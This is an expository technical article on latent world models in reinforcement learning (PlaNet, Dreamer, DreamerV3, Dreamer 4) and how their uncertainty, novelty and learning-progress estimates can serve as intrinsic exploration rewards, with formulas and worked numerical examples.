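# Using a learned world model's uncertainty, novelty and predicted progress as reward signals in reinforcement learning

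## What a latent world model is and which reward signals it can supply

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many agents learn only a rule for choosing actions, but others also learn a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state of the environment, and usually the reward, from the current state and action. Such an agent can practise on the model's predictions, so it needs much less experience in the real environment.

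Besides using a world model for practice, researchers can estimate how reliable its predictions are, how far a situation lies from its training data, and whether a predicted future leads towards success. Any of these estimates can be added to the environment's reward. The extra reward sometimes speeds up learning a lot, but it sometimes leads the agent to pursue the model's errors.

### Basic terms

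At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ (a single number) together with the next state. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability of each action in each state. These letters are standard, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a recent textbook, uses them too. The agent tries to maximise the return, the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

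$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The weights on future rewards add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. With $\gamma = 0.997$, this is about 333 steps. Waiting that long to judge an action would make learning very slow, so many agents train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from a given state. The network that holds the policy is then called the actor.

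All of this works badly when rewards are sparse. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) mentions robot manipulation tasks that register success only after the arm has reached for an object, grasped it and placed it correctly. In a toy task with four actions and a single correct sequence of ten, an agent that acts at random needs about a million attempts ($4^{10}$) on average to get its first reward. Every attempt before that returns zero, so nothing in the data favours one action over another. In realistic tasks, even after the first success, the agent still has to work out which actions led to it, because many of the earlier ones had nothing to do with it.

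### The recurrent state-space model

An agent usually receives an observation $x_t$, such as a camera image, rather than the full state. The observation leaves out part of the state and contains much detail irrelevant to the task. A latent world model therefore compresses the history of observations into a small internal latent state and predicts future latent states from it. These take up so little memory that the model can predict thousands of futures in parallel without generating images.

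Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *World Models* that many AI researchers now use "world model" to mean a general-purpose simulator, while work on model-based reinforcement learning often uses it more narrowly to mean a learned transition function plus a reward predictor. The narrow definition is more useful here because both parts feed directly into the reward that trains the policy.

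The design behind most of what follows is the recurrent state-space model. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced it for an agent named PlaNet. The later version in DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, has these parts:

| Part | Formula | Job |
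|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | carries memory forward through a recurrent network |
| Encoder (posterior) | $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | infers the random part of the state, with the observation |
| Dynamics predictor (prior) | $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ | predicts that same part without the observation |
| Reward predictor | $\hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | predicts the task reward |
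| Continue predictor | $\hat c_t \sim p(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | predicts whether the episode goes on |
| Decoder | $\hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | reconstructs the observation |

The latent state is the pair $(h_t, z_t)$, written $s_t$ from here on. Hafner and colleagues compared the pair with each half alone and found that good planning in their experiments needed both. A purely deterministic network cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner can easily exploit its inaccuracies. A purely random state has trouble retaining information for more than a few steps.

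The difference between posterior and prior matters most for reward signals. The model can compute both on recorded data, which includes the observation, but it has to rely on the prior when it runs ahead on its own. The gap between the two distributions shows how much the observation added to what the model had already predicted. This gap is usually measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

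PlaNet's training objective has two terms: reconstruct the observations well, and keep the KL divergence from posterior to prior small. DreamerV3 splits the second term in two and weights the pieces differently:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \big( \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} \big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid s_t)$$

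$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big)$$

Here $q$ is the posterior, $p$ is the prior, and sg ("stop gradient") holds its argument constant during the update. So $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ moves the prediction towards the encoding, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, with a tenth of the weight, moves the encoding towards something easier to predict. An encoding that carried no information would be perfectly predictable. The floor of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) removes the incentive to learn one, since neither KL term has any effect once it drops below that level. Because these terms don't push the KL divergence below 1 nat, using it as a measure of surprise can show some surprise even in places the agent has visited many times.

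Another weakness is that the objective trains one-step predictions, which affects every reward signal that a model computes several steps ahead. Hafner and colleagues point out that when a network has limited capacity, the model that predicts best one step ahead is generally not the one that predicts best many steps ahead. They proposed an extra loss on multi-step predictions, but their final agent did not need it.

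### One Dreamer training cycle

PlaNet had no policy network. At every step it searched for a good action sequence by trying out candidates in the model. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, replaced the search with an actor and a critic that learn from the model's predictions, and named the agent Dreamer. Its cycle repeats for as long as training lasts:

1. The actor acts in the real environment, and the agent stores the observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer. A few random episodes fill the buffer at the start.
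2. The agent draws batches of recorded sequences from the buffer and updates the world model on them.
3. From each latent state in those sequences the agent starts an imagined rollout. The actor picks an action, the prior supplies the next latent state, the reward predictor supplies a reward, and so on for a fixed number of steps. The world model stays fixed meanwhile.
4. The agent computes an imagined return for every state along the rollout.
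5. The critic moves towards those returns, and the actor moves towards actions that raise them.

Every imagined rollout starts from a replayed state, so imagination stays within a few steps of states the agent has actually visited. DreamerV3, for example, has a prediction horizon of 16. A bonus for unfamiliar states can draw the policy slightly beyond the states it has visited. The agent must then reach those new states in the real environment before the bonus can draw it further, unless the critic has already learned to predict high returns beyond the horizon.

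The imagined return in step 4 is a λ-return, a compromise between adding up the model's predicted rewards and relying on the critic:

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\big), \qquad R^\lambda_T = v_T$$

Here $v_t$ is the critic's estimate for the latent state $s_t$, $c_t$ is the predicted continuation flag and $T$ is the end of the rollout. With $\lambda = 0$, the return uses one predicted reward and the critic's estimate for the rest. With $\lambda = 1$, it adds up all the predicted rewards and uses the critic's estimate only at the end. The recursion in the 2025 paper has $v_t$ where the equation above has $v_{t+1}$, but the longer definition in *Dream to Control* shows that the value of the next state belongs there.

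Take a rollout of three steps through latent states $s_1$ to $s_4$, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.8$ and an episode that continues throughout ($c = 1$). The reward predictor gives 0, 0 and 1. The critic puts $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$ at 0.2, 0.5 and 2. The calculation runs backwards from the end:

$$R_4 = 2$$
$$R_3 = 1 + 0.9\,(0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 2) = 2.8$$
$$R_2 = 0 + 0.9\,(0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 2.8) = 2.106$$
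$$R_1 = 0 + 0.9\,(0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 2.106) \approx 1.552$$

The critic's estimate for $s_4$ accounts for 0.933 of that 1.552, or about 60%, and the reward at the third step accounts for 0.518. The critic's share is much larger in DreamerV3, where less than 5% of the discounted return falls inside the rollout, given $\gamma = 0.997$ and rewards spread evenly over time. A signal added to the predicted reward therefore affects the return mostly through the critic. In the example, an extra 0.1 at the third step raises $R_1$ by 0.052 at first, and by more once the critic has learned to include the same extra reward from later states in its estimates.

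Step 5 has changed over the years in a way that affects added rewards. The 2019 Dreamer adjusts its actor by sending gradients back through the whole imagined rollout, so any added reward has to be a differentiable function of the latent state if the actor is to learn from it directly. DreamerV3 uses the older Reinforce estimator, which needs only a number. It raises or lowers the probability of each action in proportion to

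$$\frac{R^\lambda_t - v_t}{\max(1, S)}$$

where $S$ is the spread between the 5th and the 95th percentile of returns, smoothed over time. An entropy term, which favours random behaviour, keeps the actor exploring. Dividing by $S$ lets Hafner and colleagues keep one entropy setting for every task, whatever the scale of its rewards. It also means that a large bonus can drown out the task reward without anybody touching the latter. If the bonus widens the spread of returns beyond 1, the denominator grows and the task reward's share of the update shrinks.

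### From PlaNet to Dreamer 4

PlaNet showed that planning in a learned latent space could work from images alone. On simulated control tasks, it came close to strong model-free agents, and sometimes beat them, with roughly 200 times less interaction on average. Dreamer kept this data-efficiency and scored higher, averaging 823 across 20 visual control tasks after 5 million environment steps. PlaNet averaged 332, and D4PG, the best model-free agent in the comparison, averaged 786 after 100 million steps.

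DreamerV2 applied the method to Atari games and surpassed human performance. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the main change to the world model was replacing Gaussian latent variables with categorical ones, which take values from a discrete set. DreamerV3 appeared in a 2023 preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, and then in *Nature* in 2025. With a single set of hyperparameters, it matched or beat most of the specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks in eight domains.

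The most relevant result for sparse rewards is collecting diamonds in Minecraft. An agent has to obtain 12 items in sequence within an episode of at most 36,000 steps, and experienced human players need about 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents from scratch, without human examples, and all ten found diamonds within 100 million steps. None of the other algorithms in the comparison found one. However, the action space included ready-made crafting commands, and the researchers sped up block breaking because a random policy would almost never hold a button down for hundreds of steps in a row. The agent also receives rewards at milestones along the way, which makes the task considerably easier than one with a single reward at the end.

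Dreamer 4 learns to play Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) train a transformer to predict compressed video, fine-tune it to predict the actions and rewards in a fixed dataset, and then improve the policy purely in imagined rollouts. The agent obtained diamonds, which took a sequence of over 20,000 raw mouse and keyboard actions. It also outperformed OpenAI's VPT offline agent while using a hundredth of the data.

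Two details of Dreamer 4 change how an added reward would act. A penalty keeps the policy near the behaviour in the dataset, which limits how far any bonus can move it. The actor update also uses only the sign of $R^\lambda_t - v_t$. Multiplying every reward by ten would therefore leave that part of the update unchanged, but changing the ratio between bonus and task reward can flip signs and so alter what the actor learns.

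Newer work goes beyond the Dreamer agents but has not replaced them. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* presents Newt, a world model that takes language instructions, and a benchmark of 200 control tasks. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (July 2026) still treats DreamerV3 as the representative agent of its kind.

### What the model can add to the reward

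If a Dreamer-style agent has not yet received any reward, its reward predictor has trained only on zeros and so predicts zero. (DreamerV3 also starts the output weights of the reward predictor and the critic at zero, because random starting weights can produce large imagined rewards that delay learning.) Every imagined return is then about zero whatever the actor does, so only the entropy term influences the actor's training. The agent may have an excellent model of how the world behaves and still have no incentive to seek out any particular state.

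A learned reward predictor on its own is not reward shaping. In Bahrpeyma's definition, shaping adds an auxiliary term $F$ to the environment's reward $R$, so the agent trains on $R + F$ but is still evaluated on $R$. A reward predictor is trained to reproduce $R$, so $F$ is zero if it learns perfectly. Otherwise, $F$ is the predictor's error, which nobody designed to guide the agent.

The rest of the world model, however, learns a lot without any reward. When Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals in turn, they found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on reconstructing observations and less on predicting reward and value. The model therefore contains information before the agent's first success, and an intrinsic reward, which comes from the agent's own models rather than from the environment, can use it. Three intrinsic reward signals recur in the literature.

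Uncertainty is an estimate of how unreliable a prediction is. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind relevant to exploration, because it comes from a lack of data and more data can remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as a dice roll, and remains however much data is collected. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) estimates epistemic uncertainty by ensemble disagreement, the variance among the predictions of several separately trained models.

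Novelty is how much a situation differs from past experience. It often accompanies uncertainty, and many authors use the words interchangeably, but either can occur without the other. A model that generalises well will easily predict a room with new wallpaper, even though the room is novel. The movement of a familiar joint in a robot's leg can stay hard to predict because the network is too small to capture it.

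Predicted progress is a score for how far a state, or a whole imagined rollout, has advanced towards completing the task. It differs from learning progress, which is the rate at which the model's own predictions improve. Unlike uncertainty and novelty, a progress score requires some notion of what success looks like, so if the model's training data contains no successes, that notion has to come from elsewhere.

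Engineers can put such a signal into the reward in three ways. Write $\hat r_t$ for the predicted task reward, $u_t$ for the signal and $\beta$ and $\kappa$ for positive weights:

- Bonus: $\tilde r_t = \hat r_t + \beta u_t$. The agent seeks out states where the signal is high.
- Penalty: $\tilde r_t = \hat r_t - \kappa u_t$. The agent avoids them.
- Potential: $\tilde r_t = \hat r_t + \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. The agent earns the discounted change in a score $\Phi$ from one state to the next.

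The potential form works well for progress scores. Bahrpeyma describes a 1998 failure in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards a goal and rode in circles to collect it repeatedly. Under the potential form, the penalty for riding away from the goal cancels the bonus for riding towards it, up to discounting. Under the standard assumptions, with a fixed $\Phi$, adding this reward doesn't change which policy is best for the task.

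Some evidence suggests that a bonus improves performance in agents of this type. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) reports that intrinsic motivation, together with two other changes, significantly improved performance across Atari games with limited data, simulated control tasks and Craftax, a grid-based survival game. In its ablations, each component contributed to the improvement.

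Whether uncertainty should bring the agent a bonus or a penalty depends largely on whether the agent can still gather data. When an agent like DreamerV3 visits an uncertain region, it collects observations that improve the model, and the bonus there fades. An agent that trains only on a fixed dataset, as Dreamer 4 does, never receives those observations. A bonus would keep sending its policy into regions where the model may be wrong and cannot be corrected, so a penalty is usually safer.

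## Computing uncertainty and novelty from the model

Using uncertainty as a bonus or a penalty requires a way to measure it. DreamerV3 predicts a probability for each possible value of the random part of the next latent state, but these probabilities only describe the predicted randomness of the outcome. A network can still assign high probability to a wrong outcome in a situation that was missing from its training data. Researchers have therefore proposed several separate measures, which differ mostly in how they handle randomness.

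### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Take a fair coin, coded 0 for tails and 1 for heads, and a model that predicts each toss $x$ with a single number $p$. Its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-p)^2] = 0.25 + (p-0.5)^2$$

A model that predicts a 0.9 probability of heads for a fair coin has an expected squared error of 0.41. Training can remove 0.16 of this by moving the prediction to 0.5, so that part reflects epistemic uncertainty. The other 0.25 is the variance of the coin flip, which is aleatoric. The errors an agent observes contain both parts.

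Some uncertainty doesn't fit neatly into either category. Ermolov and Sebe (2020), in *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, treat partial observability as a separate source. An agent in a labyrinth may not know what the next room contains, however long it has trained. Looking into the room removes that uncertainty for the rest of the episode without changing the network's weights. Limited capacity is another source. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, give the example of a robot arm pushing a bunch of keys. The movement is deterministic but so hard to predict that the agent could get stuck playing with the keys.

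### Prediction error and the noisy-television problem

The simplest measure is the model's error after the fact:

$$u_t = \lVert \hat\phi(s_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(x_{t+1})$ is an encoding of the next observation and $\hat\phi$ is the model's prediction of it. The error is high in places the model hasn't learned and falls as it learns them. But the squared error for the coin stays at 0.25, so an agent that earns a bonus for prediction error can keep tossing the coin forever.

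This is known as the noisy-television problem, after an agent that stays in front of a screen of static because it can never predict the next frame. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on itself. The difference matters for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), a well-known prediction-error reward. ICM trains its encoding by using the observations before and after an action to predict which action the agent took. Static unrelated to the action doesn't help with this prediction, so the encoding can leave it out. If the agent has a remote control, the picture does depend on the action, and the encoding no longer filters it out.

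Ermolov and Sebe instead train their encoder to give similar encodings to frames close together in time. The encoder should therefore largely discard changes that differ from frame to frame, such as leaves moving in the wind, and keep slower ones, such as the agent's movement through a level. A whitening step, which keeps the features uncorrelated and with equal variance, prevents the encoder from giving every frame the same encoding. The reward is the prediction error in this 32-dimensional space, and the agent recomputes it whenever it replays a transition, so it is never out of date. Ermolov and Sebe report a significant improvement over earlier methods on Atari games with sparse rewards. Because the encoder filters by timescale, however, it could still keep slow randomness and discard fast but learnable events.

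### Random network distillation

An agent can measure novelty without predicting what happens next. If there are few states, it can count its visits $N$ to each one and use $N^{-1/2}$ as a bonus, which is 1 after the first visit and 0.1 after the hundredth. Images and latent states rarely repeat exactly, so counting them directly doesn't work.

Random network distillation (RND) is a substitute for counting. A network $f$ with fixed random weights converts each state into a vector, and another network $g$ learns to reproduce that vector:

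$$u_t = \lVert g(s_t) - f(s_t) \rVert^2$$

The error is small for states like those $g$ has often trained on. A coin has only two outcomes, so $g$ soon learns both and the bonus disappears. With static, the same picture almost never appears twice, so the bonus persists. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports this failure in a grid world where RND received the pixels of a noisy screen. Each visit produced a newly sampled picture, and the novelty persisted.

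### Ensemble disagreement

Pathak and colleagues use ensemble disagreement as the reward. Each model in the ensemble starts from different random weights and trains on its own bootstrap sample, a random selection of the data drawn with replacement. With $K$ models, or members, where member $k$ predicts $\mu_k(s_t, a_t)$ and the average prediction is $\bar\mu$, the disagreement is

$$D(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \mu_k(s_t,a_t) - \bar\mu(s_t,a_t) \rVert^2$$

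Suppose five members predict 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 1.4 and 0.0 for an unfamiliar state. Their mean is 0.6, the squared deviations add up to 1.26, and dividing by 4 gives a disagreement of 0.315. After the agent has visited the state and the members have trained on the new data, they predict 0.58, 0.62, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.59. The mean is still 0.6, but the disagreement is now 0.00025, so almost none of the bonus is left. (Pathak and colleagues divide by $K$ rather than $K-1$, which makes every value 20% smaller for five members but doesn't change how states rank.)

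Computing disagreement doesn't require the next observation, so an agent can do it before acting, including at every step of an imagined rollout. Plan2Explore, the exploration agent that Sekar and colleagues built on Dreamer, relies on this.

Using disagreement as the reward can also avoid the noisy-television problem. When the ensemble members train on coin tosses with a squared-error loss, their predictions all move towards the mean, 0.5. Their error stays at 0.25, but their disagreement goes to zero.

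Pathak and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by another 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Even after training converged, prediction error gave more reward for the 1s than for the 0s, while disagreement fell almost to zero for both. Disagreement also outperformed prediction error in a 3D maze with a television that the agent could control. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

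Dropout, which imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network, did worse than an actual ensemble on Atari games with random repetition of actions. On the standard games, the variance of the ensemble members' errors did much worse than the variance of their predictions. For example, if the true value is 0.6 and two members predict 0.2 and 1.0, both have a squared error of 0.16, so the variance of their errors is zero although they disagree strongly.

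### Why disagreement approximates information gain

The best data for an explorer are those expected to teach it most about the environment. Sekar and colleagues express this as the mutual information between the next observation's encoding $e_{t+1}$ and the unknown parameters $w$ of the correct model:

$$I(e_{t+1}; w \mid s_t, a_t) = H(e_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - H(e_{t+1} \mid w, s_t, a_t)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The second is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the parameters. The difference is the epistemic part. For a well-studied fair coin, both terms are $\ln 2$, so the expected gain is zero.

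Computing this exactly would require a probability distribution over all possible network weights. Sekar and colleagues simplify it in three steps:

1. They replace that distribution with the $K$ members, each equally probable.
2. They treat each member's prediction as a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$. In $d$ dimensions the second term is then $\frac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi e \sigma^2)$, the same for every state and action, so it has no effect on which action is best.
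3. The first term is now the entropy of a mixture of $K$ Gaussians, which has no closed formula. It grows as their means move apart, so they use the variance of the means instead.

How good is this substitute? Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, use the fact that a Gaussian has at least as much entropy as any other distribution with the same covariance. For a single predicted number, this gives

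$$I \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{V}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $V$ is the variance of the members' means, dividing by $K$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the bound in the five-member example falls from 0.112 nats to 0.0001. While $V$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, the bound is roughly proportional to the disagreement, which supports the substitution. For large $V$ the two come apart. The most an observation can reveal in this approximation is which member is right, so the gain can't exceed $\ln K$, or 1.61 nats for five members. The variance has no such limit and can give extreme predictions far too much weight.

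### Latent Bayesian surprise

A recurrent state-space model provides another measure without any additional networks. Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, reward the KL divergence from the posterior to the prior, which in Dreamer's notation is

$$u_t = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_{t+1} \mid h_{t+1}, x_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(z_{t+1} \mid h_{t+1})\big]$$

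This divergence equals the cross-entropy between posterior and prior minus the entropy of the posterior. Mazzaglia and colleagues conclude that using it as a reward leads the agent to seek surprising outcomes but avoid random states, where the posterior should have high entropy.

The coin shows a weakness in this argument. If the latent state records the result of the toss, the posterior is certain, the prior gives each side a probability of one half, and the divergence is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats on every toss, however long training lasts. The bonus disappears only if the encoder leaves the result out. Dreamer trains its latent state to reconstruct the observation, which favors keeping the result.

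The measure nevertheless did well in their experiments. They took Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and added an extra number to the state that behaves like a one-pixel television. An extra action redraws the number at random. In one version the car freezes while the agent uses this remote control, and in the other it keeps moving without engine power. The agents received no task reward, and the table shows the average percentage of the original state space that they covered over eight seeds:

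| Method | No noise | Car freezes | Car keeps moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 91.75 | 82.38 | 87.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 90.88 | 68.75 | 77.38 |
| ICM | 91.75 | 28.75 | 17.25 |
| RND | 67.38 | 30.75 | 28.38 |
| Random actions | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.62 |

ICM lost most of its coverage. Disagreement lost 24% and 15%, but random actions lost about the same proportions (23% and 16%), so some of that loss may come from time spent on the remote. RND was already well behind without noise. A single noisy number is also a much easier test than a screen full of static.

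### Learning progress

Another approach is to reward improvement in the model, an idea that Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer. If $L$ is the prediction loss on a transition, the reward compares an older copy of the model with the current one:

$$u_t = L_{\text{old}}(s_t, a_t, x_{t+1}) - L_{\text{new}}(s_t, a_t, x_{t+1})$$

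Once both copies predict 0.5 for the coin, they have the same loss and the reward is zero. The reward is also zero for the bunch of keys if the network is too small to improve its predictions of them.

Measured progress depends on which data are used for the comparison. Suppose each update moves the prediction $p$ a tenth of the way towards the latest toss $x$. The squared error on that toss falls from $(x-p)^2$ to $0.81(x-p)^2$, so the apparent progress is 0.19 times the original squared error. Rewarding this progress amounts to rewarding prediction error, and the reward never stops. In *Curiosity-Critic*, rewarding the reduction in error after one gradient update gave spurious reward on noisy cells and could do worse than exploring at random.

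Kim and colleagues reduce the noise by comparing the current model with a moving average of its past weights:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \gamma_p\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma_p)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

With their setting of $\gamma_p = 0.9995$, the average goes back roughly 2,000 updates. The agent can give up on transitions that are hard but learnable if the old model is too recent, and it overestimates how much it still has to learn if the model is too old. They tested the method in a virtual room where the agent could turn to watch objects that stood still, moved periodically, moved at random or behaved like animals or people. The method needed less data than every alternative, including RND and disagreement, for seven of the eight lifelike behaviours. However, the agent received the positions of visible objects rather than images, and the error bars cover only the best five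 of ten seeds.

Hou and colleagues train a second network to predict the error that the previous version of the model would make. The reward is this predicted error minus the current model's error. They report faster convergence, wider exploration of a 3D maze and higher scores on Atari games. Their theorem gives a lower bound and shows that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. It doesn't guarantee that the more informative of two transitions gets the larger reward, although they describe the reward as rising monotonically with information gain.

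### Limits of disagreement

The coin argument for disagreement assumes unlimited data. If each ensemble member predicts the average of its own bootstrap sample, the variance across members after $n$ tosses is about $0.25/n$, or 0.0025 after 100 tosses. For a screen with 4,096 independent black-or-white pixels, the total disagreement is 4,096 times as large, about 10 after 100 frames. Disagreement about a noiseless corridor visited equally often could already be close to zero. The reward for watching the television does eventually fade, but Hou and colleagues argue that with methods of this kind it fades so slowly that noise dominates early exploration.

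Joseph and colleagues ran a controlled test on DreamerV2 with five seeds per task. In three grid worlds with a noisy screen that responded to the agent's actions, RND and ICM fell to nearly zero successes, while Plan2Explore kept succeeding. Joseph and colleagues describe disagreement as immune to such noise by construction. But in a maze where the agent controls a four-legged robot, Plan2Explore covered less ground with the noise than without it. Their own method, Conditional Information Gain (CIG), uses the same kind of ensemble as Plan2Explore and kept nearly all its coverage, so Plan2Explore's drop seems to come at least partly from how it turns disagreement into reward. RND, which did poorly in the noisy grid worlds, kept most of its coverage on a button puzzle with the same kind of distraction.

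Members can also make the same wrong prediction. If all five predict 0.6 and the true value is 1.4, the disagreement is zero and the squared error is 0.64. Different starting weights and bootstrap samples make this less likely, but the members usually share an architecture, a replay buffer and an encoder. If the encoder gives two different situations the same latent state, an ensemble whose only input is the latent state can't distinguish them. Kim and colleagues raise the opposite problem, that members may never converge on the same prediction when the targets are complex, so disagreement can persist where there is nothing left to learn.

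Noise that varies between states causes another error. Suppose the variance $V$ of the ensemble members' predictions is 0.1 in two states, but the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.01 in one and 1 in the other. The disagreement reward is the same in both states, but the bound on information gain is 1.20 nats in the quiet state and 0.048 in the noisy one, about 25 times less. Sekar and colleagues note that disagreement still measures what the agent can learn about the mean when the noise variance is assumed to be fixed. It doesn't measure what the agent might learn about the spread, such as whether an outcome with a mean of 0.5 is always 0.5 or is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

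CIG partly accounts for noise through its reward:

$$u_t = \ln\big(D_t + \sigma^2 d - \text{overlap}_t\big)$$

$D_t$ is the disagreement at step $t$, and "overlap" is the part already explained by disagreement earlier in the same imagined rollout. The noise term makes small disagreements count for little. But $\sigma^2$ is a single estimate from the ensemble's errors on training data, so it doesn't distinguish quiet states from noisy ones. When Joseph and colleagues removed parts of the formula in the robot maze, they found no separate benefit from the noise term, and the overlap term accounted for most of the gain in speed. A more direct solution, one of Hou and colleagues' baselines, is to predict the noise in each state and subtract it from the prediction error. For the coin that gives $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$, but the agent may need a lot of data before its noise estimates are reliable.

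Finally, the encoder usually changes during training. A familiar observation can then get a new encoding that the ensemble members haven't yet learned, so their disagreement rises although nothing in the environment is new. The members may also agree more just because the encoder has dropped some detail. Pathak and colleagues avoided this in games and mazes by predicting the features of a fixed random network. The comparison by Joseph and colleagues can't isolate the effect of a changing encoder, since every method in it learns its latent states during training.

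### Practical choices

Pathak et al., Sekar et al. and Joseph et al. all use five ensemble members. *InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) uses eight on DreamerV3. If the predictions for a single number followed a normal distribution, a variance computed from five of them would have a relative error of about 71%, and from eight about 53%. Averaging over many predicted numbers reduces this error, so a few more members may not matter much. The members can also be small. Sekar et al. use networks with two hidden layers that predict one step ahead, and report that these add little computation because the networks train in parallel across all time steps.

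In Plan2Explore, the ensemble members predict the encoder's output for the next image. In Khanzada and Kwon's version, they predict the next random latent state, which in DreamerV3 consists of 1,024 probabilities (32 variables with 32 classes each). Khanzada and Kwon average the variance over all 1,024. Summing the variances instead would make the bonus 1,024 times as large, so a value of $\beta$ from one implementation can be useless in another.

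Khanzada and Kwon stop gradients from reaching the world model while they train the ensemble members. Otherwise, the encoder could reduce disagreement by making its latent states easier to predict rather than by learning more about the environment. They normalise the signal by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation plus a constant $\epsilon$. Their $\epsilon$ is 1, which is large next to a variance of probabilities, so the division would do little to amplify a weak disagreement signal. Subtracting the mean gives states with below-average disagreement a negative reward, which can encourage an agent to end an episode early.

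Their experiment compares disagreement, RND and ICM as reward signals for the same agent in a driving simulator. After 500,000 steps without task reward, the agent trained on disagreement completed 73.2% of test drives in a town it had never seen, compared with 55.8% for RND and 48.6% for ICM. After another 10,000 steps with a lane-following reward, RND was slightly ahead of disagreement, at 95.0% to 93.7%.

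Some of these measures require the real next observation, which an imagined rollout doesn't contain. An agent can still use them in imagination if it trains a small network to predict them from the latent state, but that network adds its own errors.

| Measure | What it needs | Direct use in imagined rollouts | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction error | One prediction model and the next observation | No | Any randomness, or dynamics too complex for the network |
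| ICM | A forward model, a model that infers the action, and the next observation | No | Randomness that the agent's actions can trigger |
| RND | One fixed random network and one trained network | Yes | Noise that keeps producing new states |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several prediction models, usually five or more | Yes | Little data on noisy states, shared errors, unequal noise, a changing encoder |
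| Latent Bayesian surprise | The world model's prior and posterior, and the next observation | No | Random outcomes that the latent state records |
| Learning progress | An older copy of the model or a network that predicts its error, and the next observation | No | Progress measured on data just used for training, or skills that improve only after a long delay |

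## Training an exploration policy inside the model

An agent can compute ensemble disagreement at each step of an imagined rollout, so it can use disagreement as the reward to train an exploration policy inside the world model. The policy then collects data in the environment. Plan2Explore works this way, and several later agents build on it.

### Expected and retrospective novelty

Many curiosity methods compute a state's novelty only after the agent has reached it. The agent then receives a bonus and changes its policy to go there more often. By the time it returns, the model may already have trained on that state and have little left to learn from it.

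With a world model, an agent can learn to seek out a state it has never visited. Suppose an agent has seen a door at the end of a corridor but has never gone through it. In some imagined rollouts, the actor walks to the door and opens it, and the ensemble members disagree about what comes next. If this disagreement gives a reward of 0.5 and the door is ten steps away, the reward's present value with a discount factor of 0.99 is $0.5 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.45$, so the actor learns to walk towards the door. This works even if the model predicts the room behind the door incorrectly, as long as it can predict the way there.

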